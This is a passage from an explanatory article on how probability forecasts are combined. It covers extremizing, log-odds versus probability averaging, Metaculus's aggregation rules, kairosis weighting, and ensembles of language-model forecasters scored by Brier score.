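| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This may largely explain why the range fitted in 2014 was so wide. A factor of 2 is reasonable for ten people who share half their information, but far too high for ten who read the same newspapers. Satopää and colleagues therefore advised averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together, and extremizing more when many diverse forecasters work separately.

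They also expected more extremizing for groups with more expertise, which seems to contradict the companion study's finding that experts were less underconfident. The formula does give a higher factor when δ rises and λ stays fixed. But experts on a subject probably know many of the same facts, and more overlap lowers the factor.

The model can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single question. Forecasts far from 50% suggest well-informed forecasters, and similar forecasts suggest shared information. This works only to the extent that the forecasts are calibrated and the base rate is 50%. If forecasters disagree because of random errors, those errors are counted as separate information, and the model extremizes too much.

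Satopää and colleagues also proved that, when forecasters have different amounts of information, the average probit is more likely to need extremizing than not. The proof holds for any pattern of overlap in the forecasters' information, but "more likely than not" can mean a probability barely above 50%, and the proof doesn't support using a large extremizing factor.

Neyman and Roughgarden asked in 2021 which factor is safest when the overlap in forecasters' information is unknown. According to Sevilla, their answer approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. This factor guards against the pattern of information that would make it perform worst, among patterns that satisfy a condition called projective substitutes. The condition roughly means that each additional forecaster's information adds less than the one before. It excludes cases such as two halves of a password,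 where each half is useless alone.

Their result is for numerical estimates scored by squared error, and Sevilla applied it to log odds by analogy. Neyman commented on Sevilla's post that the factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that a rule could do better by extremizing less when the forecasts are close together, since close forecasts suggest overlapping information. So √3 is a reasonable default when there is no track record, but the proof does not show that it is the best factor for probabilities.

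### When to move towards the middle

Neyman and Roughgarden's method moves the aggregate away from a baseline, which doesn't have to be 50%. The choice of baseline can reverse the direction of the correction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% is more extreme there than one of 30%, although 40% is closer to 50%.

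Suppose the usual chance of rain in Phoenix is 10%, and two forecasters each say 30% because they have evidence that makes rain more likely. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, each piece multiplies the odds of rain by 3.86, and together they raise the probability from 10% to 62%. The logit aggregator with a = 2 instead gives 16%, which is lower than either forecast, because it extremizes from 50% rather than from 10%.

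Lichtendahl and colleagues explain extremizing as removing repeated prior information. Every forecast includes the base rate, so an average of several gives it too much weight. Evidence that the forecasters share is a reason to make the average less extreme, because the average counts it more than once.

Their model for yes-or-no data shows both effects. For example, suppose two forecasters have each seen two flips of a coin whose bias could be anything. One saw two heads and says 75%. The other saw one head and one tail and says 50%. The average is 62.5%. If they saw four separate flips, three were heads, and the right aggregate is 66.7%. If they both saw one of the flips, it must have been a head, so there were only two heads in three flips, and the right aggregate is 60%, closer to the 50% baseline than the average is. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing.

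They tested a version of their method on forecasts of mortgage defaults and defective used cars from several statistical and machine-learning algorithms, and found it more accurate than existing rules. Models trained on the same data often pick up the same patterns, so overlap between their forecasts is a serious concern. Such datasets also have many known outcomes from which to estimate a base rate, while a panel forecasting an unusual political event does not.

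### Averaging probabilities or log odds

Some writers reject log odds even for the initial average. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each assign 50% to a different event and 25% to the other two. Averaging their log odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while averaging their probabilities gives each event one third. Extremizing the log odds average moves the total much further from 100%. With a = 2 and a baseline of 50%, each event gets 18.8% and the total is 56%.

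A forecaster can rescale the results to add up to 100%. The essay's author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. This is a defect for questions with several possible answers, but it matters less when each question stands alone.

The essay also describes a case where averaging probabilities is exactly right, in which one expert has all the useful information but nobody can tell which expert that is. Averaging probabilities also limits the damage from an unreliable source. If nine people say 50% and one says one in a billion, averaging the probabilities gives 45%, while averaging the log odds gives 11%.

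A commenter replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which makes the ticket seem well worth buying, while averaging the log odds gives about one in 20 million. Another commenter simulated experts who observe a developing situation at different times. Those who looked later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds was usually more accurate.

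In these examples, an extreme forecast may come from good information or from a mistake, and the forecast alone doesn't show which. Averaging log odds is the better default for single yes-or-no questions when the forecasters are competent, and tests on data from the forecasting site Metaculus also support this. The case for averaging probabilities is stronger when the outcomes are mutually exclusive or the forecasters are careless. The median also limits the influence of wild forecasts, but it ignores how confident the other forecasters are.

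### Separating bias, information and noise

Accuracy scores show which aggregation rule did best, but not why. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides the gains from aggregation into changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is systematic error, such as overestimating the chance of change. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgment that varies with the true causes of the event, and noise is the remaining variation. The model estimates all three from past forecasts and outcomes, first for individuals and then for an aggregate of their forecasts.

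The data came from four years of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. It also grouped the top 2% each year as "superforecasters".

Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also reduced bias and made better use of information spread across the group. So did aggregators based on Bayesian models. This fits Baron and colleagues' argument that averaging does not solve the problem of missing information.

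One of the Bayesian methods also addresses the weakness of treating all disagreement as separate information. Without noise, there is a limit to how much well-informed people can disagree, so the method can estimate a minimum level of noise from very large disagreements. But it needs the probability that forecasters would have given from their shared information alone. Satopää and colleagues used 50% because the tournaments did not routinely collect this probability. That is a doubtful starting point for their data, since they had reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

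## How Metaculus and language-model systems aggregate forecasts

People on Metaculus give probabilities directly instead of trading as they would in a prediction market. The site displays an aggregate for each question, called the Community Prediction. For yes-or-no questions, this is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. It doesn't use track records or extremizing, so it is close to the simple rules that did well in research on point forecasts.

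### The Community Prediction

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting with n = 1. Each gets a weight proportional to e^√n. To find the weighted median, the site adds up the weights in order from the lowest probability to the highest and takes the forecast at which the running total passes half of the total weight.

Suppose five people forecast 30%, 40%, 45%, 60% and 70%, in that order:

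| Forecast | n | Share of the weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 40% | 2 | 14.1% | 23.4% |
| 45% | 3 | 19.3% | 42.7% |
| 60% | 4 | 25.3% | 68.0% |
| 70% | 5 | 32.0% | 100% |

The plain median is 45%, but the weighted median is 60%.

With 100 forecasters, the newest 10 forecasts get about 43% of the weight and the newest 13 get just over half. This fits Metaculus's rule of thumb that roughly √N people must update to change the aggregate of N forecasters substantially. Because older forecasts count for less, averaging cancels less of the random error. If all 100 forecasters had independent errors of the same size, a mean with these weights would be only about as precise as a plain mean of 34 of them.

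The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so a forecast can be months old and still be the newest. Metaculus partly deals with this by withdrawing a forecast, by default, after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. It also leaves bots out of the aggregate by default, and hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones.

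When several questions cover mutually exclusive outcomes, Metaculus takes a separate median for each and doesn't force the total to 100%. In the earlier example of three experts who each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two, every median is 25%, so the total is 75%.

### The Metaculus Prediction

Metaculus also used to calculate a more complex aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to people with better track records, adjusted for their calibration, and extremized the result. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024, and it now appears only in a tool for exploring different aggregates.

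The Metaculus Prediction was usually only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 and 0.127 over all questions and times. The difference was larger further from resolution. One year before resolution, the scores were 0.111 and 0.145 on 334 questions, while at resolution they were 0.087 and 0.092 on 1,710. Track records and extremizing may help more when there is little recent news, but questions that stay open for over a year are few and probably unusual.

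### Comparing rules on Metaculus questions

An online commenter used Brier scores and log scores to compare several aggregation rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, most of which had between 34 and 188 forecasters. The log score here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better and confident errors raise the score sharply.

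| Rule | Brier, recency weights | Brier, equal weights | Log, recency weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log odds | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.370 | 0.409 |
| Average log odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.131 | 0.386 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

Recency weights lowered the Brier score by 0.013 to 0.016, about twice as much as averaging log odds instead of probabilities did. The comparison seems to have used the final forecasts on each question, when old forecasts are most out of date, so recency weights may help less earlier on. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.110, but on only 722 of the questions, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

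The geometric mean of the probabilities did slightly better than average log odds, scoring 0.114 with recency weights. The rule is inconsistent, because its probabilities for "yes" and "no” add up to less than 100%. It slightly lowers the forecast probability of "yes", which happened to help because Metaculus users overestimated how often questions would resolve yes. Correcting for that bias directly would probably work as well without the inconsistency.

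Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and made the log score worse. A factor of 1.5 later did better on recent questions. However, the commenter pointed out that, by Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts were about 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% since, so a factor that fits old questions may be too high for new ones. A fairer test used only the previous 100 questions to choose the factor for each new one. Over about 200 questions, this method performed almost the same as the median and as average log odds without extremizing.

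One likely reason is that Metaculus forecasters can see the crowd's forecast. Suppose the Community Prediction is 70%, and two people find separate pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 1.5. Both raise their forecasts to 78%. Together their evidence justifies 84%, which requires an extremizing factor of only 1.32. A factor of 2 would give 92%, because it would count the crowd's information twice. If the second person also learns about the first one's evidence, perhaps from the comments, they will forecast 84% directly. The newest forecast then includes all the information, so giving it more weight moves the aggregate toward 84% without extremizing.

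### Choosing the best forecasters

If some forecasters are consistently better than others, using only their forecasts might improve the aggregate. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, the employee selected the 5 to 30 people with the best reputation scores at the time and aggregated their forecasts with the site's usual rule.

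The best five forecasters did worse than everyone else combined. The best 30 beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no selected group clearly beat the full Community Prediction. Removing the people with the lowest reputation scores made the aggregate slightly worse. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave better forecasters more weight without discarding the others, usually did best.

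The test was somewhat unfair to small groups, because they update less often than a large crowd and their forecasts become outdated. Reputation scores are also a rough measure of skill. New users start slightly below zero, so removing low scorers may mostly remove newcomers. A 2014 comparison by Mannes across 90 datasets, which used absolute errors instead of Brier scores, did find a small advantage for select groups. On Metaculus, the results support giving modest weight to track record more than they support using a small panel.

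### Weighting forecasts by when the news changed

Recency weights discount forecasts gradually as they age, but one news report can make every earlier forecast obsolete. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2025) proposed a method for detecting such sudden changes from the forecasts themselves.

Kairosis divides the range from 0% to 100% into five equal bins. For each point in the sequence, it compares how the forecasts before and after that point fall into the bins and calculates the probability that the latest change in opinion happened there. The prior probability of a change between any two consecutive forecasts is 10%. A forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the latest change, and the aggregate is the weighted median.

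Forecasts on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019 rose in early August 2017. Two months later, kairosis gave forecasts made after the rise weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier forecasts weights below 0.25.

Hassoun and colleagues tested the method on 650 Metaculus questions with an average of 893 forecasts each, and scored the aggregates at three points in each question's life:

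| Weights | Brier score of the median | Brier score of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 |
| Newest 20% only | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |

Exponential decay made the median worse, although recency weights helped a lot in the other comparison, probably because the decay was too fast. The exponential weights fell by almost two thirds after ten newer forecasts, however many there were in total, so the aggregate depended on a handful of people. With the Metaculus weights and 893 forecasters, the same fall takes about 62 newer forecasts. Hassoun and colleagues did not test the Metaculus weights, and their data did not identify forecasters, so people who updated often counted many times. Their results therefore don't show that kairosis would beat the Community Prediction.

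### The AIA Forecaster

Large language models can also forecast events. Their forecasts vary from run to run, so the same aggregation problem arises even with one model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents search the news independently and each give a probability for the same question. A supervisor, also a language model, finds where the agents disagree and runs more searches to settle those points. Its answer replaces the average of the agents' forecasts only when it has high confidence in the change.

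The last step is Platt scaling, which recalibrates forecasts by stretching or shrinking their log odds. The system multiplies the log odds by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor of √3, which turns 70% into 81%. The logit aggregator extremizes average log odds in the same way.

Alur and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets, forecasting sites and public datasets:

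| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that runs more searches | 0.1125 |
| Average log odds, extremized by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Average of ten runs, then Platt scaling by √3 | 0.1076 |

Extremizing helped more than averaging did, and about four times as much as the supervisor did. The complete system also scored 0.1076, so the supervisor appears to add little once the forecasts have been extremized. A supervisor that couldn't run new searches scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten forecasts scored even worse, at 0.1191.

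The factor of √3 worked well here for a different reason from the one in the theory. Ten runs of one system share most of their information, so under the partial-information model they would need very little extremizing. Alur and colleagues instead found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, perhaps 60% when the evidence supports 85%. The extremizing mostly corrects this underconfidence in individual forecasts. The best factor in hindsight was 2.27. Fitting the scaling to a different set of questions gave a score of 0.1104, which was better than no scaling but worse than using √3.

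The system scored 0.1076 and the median of about eight superforecasters per question scored 0.1110, but the difference was not statistically significant. Extremizing also improved the superforecasters' median, but the system still scored slightly better, even with the extremizing factor that worked best for the superforecasters. In a survey of the general public, the median forecast scored 0.1450 and the mean scored 0.1586. The superforecasters' median and mean scored almost the same, as one would expect if the public made more wild errors.

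Prediction markets were harder to beat. On 322 questions from heavily traded markets, each forecast on five dates, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106 (lower is better). A weighted average that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, slightly better than the market alone, which is consistent with Bates and Granger's work. In a live test, the system scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but only 64 of the markets had closed.

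### Correlated errors in crowds of models

Averaging repeated runs of the same system removes only the errors that differ between runs. The Brier score of an average forecast equals the average score of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. For the AIA Forecaster, averaging ten runs lowered the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, so the runs typically differed from their average by about 6.5 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, an unlimited number of runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. The remaining error comes from uncertainty in the outcomes themselves and from mistakes that every run shares.

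Different models might make more varied mistakes. In a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people, but the study used only 31 questions. More recent work suggests that this variety is limited. According to Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Aitchison and colleagues found that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a somewhat weaker model with different errors may add more to a group. Jeddi and colleagues found that more accurate models also agree more with human crowds. If so, better models will add less new information when combined with human forecasts.

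Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities without letting them search the web. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, so none could have memorized the answers. The average of the models' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The median scored worse, at 0.343. A logistic regression that learned weights from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241.

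Douven attributes this improvement to differences in the models' errors. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' did tend to get larger weights (rank correlation 0.48), while individual accuracy was almost unrelated to the weights. With only 15 models, though, that correlation could be due to chance.

Much of the improvement may come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. A simple formula that used only the difference between two models' probabilities scored 0.243. It can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it avoids the largest penalties for confident mistakes. The learned weights also added some information, since they ranked likely events above unlikely ones better than the average did. Extremizing would have been the wrong correction for these models, which relied on memory and were overconfident. The AIA Forecaster's agents, which could search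 the news, were too cautious.

The models' lack of search also limits what Douven's comparison with people can show. On a larger set of 208 questions, the average of the models scored 0.266, while the play-money market Manifold scored 0.132 using prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended.

Peng and colleagues had far more data for estimating weights. They used forecasts from 70 models on ForecastBench and sorted them into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In every group, they tested whether two weaker models could match the strongest one:

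| Rule for combining two weaker models | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 6% | 66% |
| Average log odds | 5% | 61% |
| Learned weights on log odds | 7% | 91% |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28% | 96% |

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with learned weights on probabilities matched or beat the strongest model. This count overstates the benefit of pairing because it relies on the best pair in each group, chosen in hindsight. The 28% figure is a better guide to how an arbitrary pair performs. Using three to five models instead of two brought little further improvement.

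These results fit the earlier arithmetic on estimating weights, since two weights are easy to estimate from at least 500 outcomes. The learned weights also didn't have to sum to one, so they could correct a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating the models individually could not generally explain the gains. However, they split the data at random, and some questions were variants of one another, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one. Related questions could therefore be in both the training and test data, which probably made the learned weights look somewhat better.

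In another test, neither groups of models nor combinations of models and people beat the best single model. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could know the results. Each model produced a ranking by comparing every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final fundraising ranking, while the human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

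The best model is a demanding benchmark because nobody could have known for certain which model it would be before the projects closed. Some of its lead may also be luck, since with 30 projects a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87. Someone who had to choose a model in advance might still have done better with an average.
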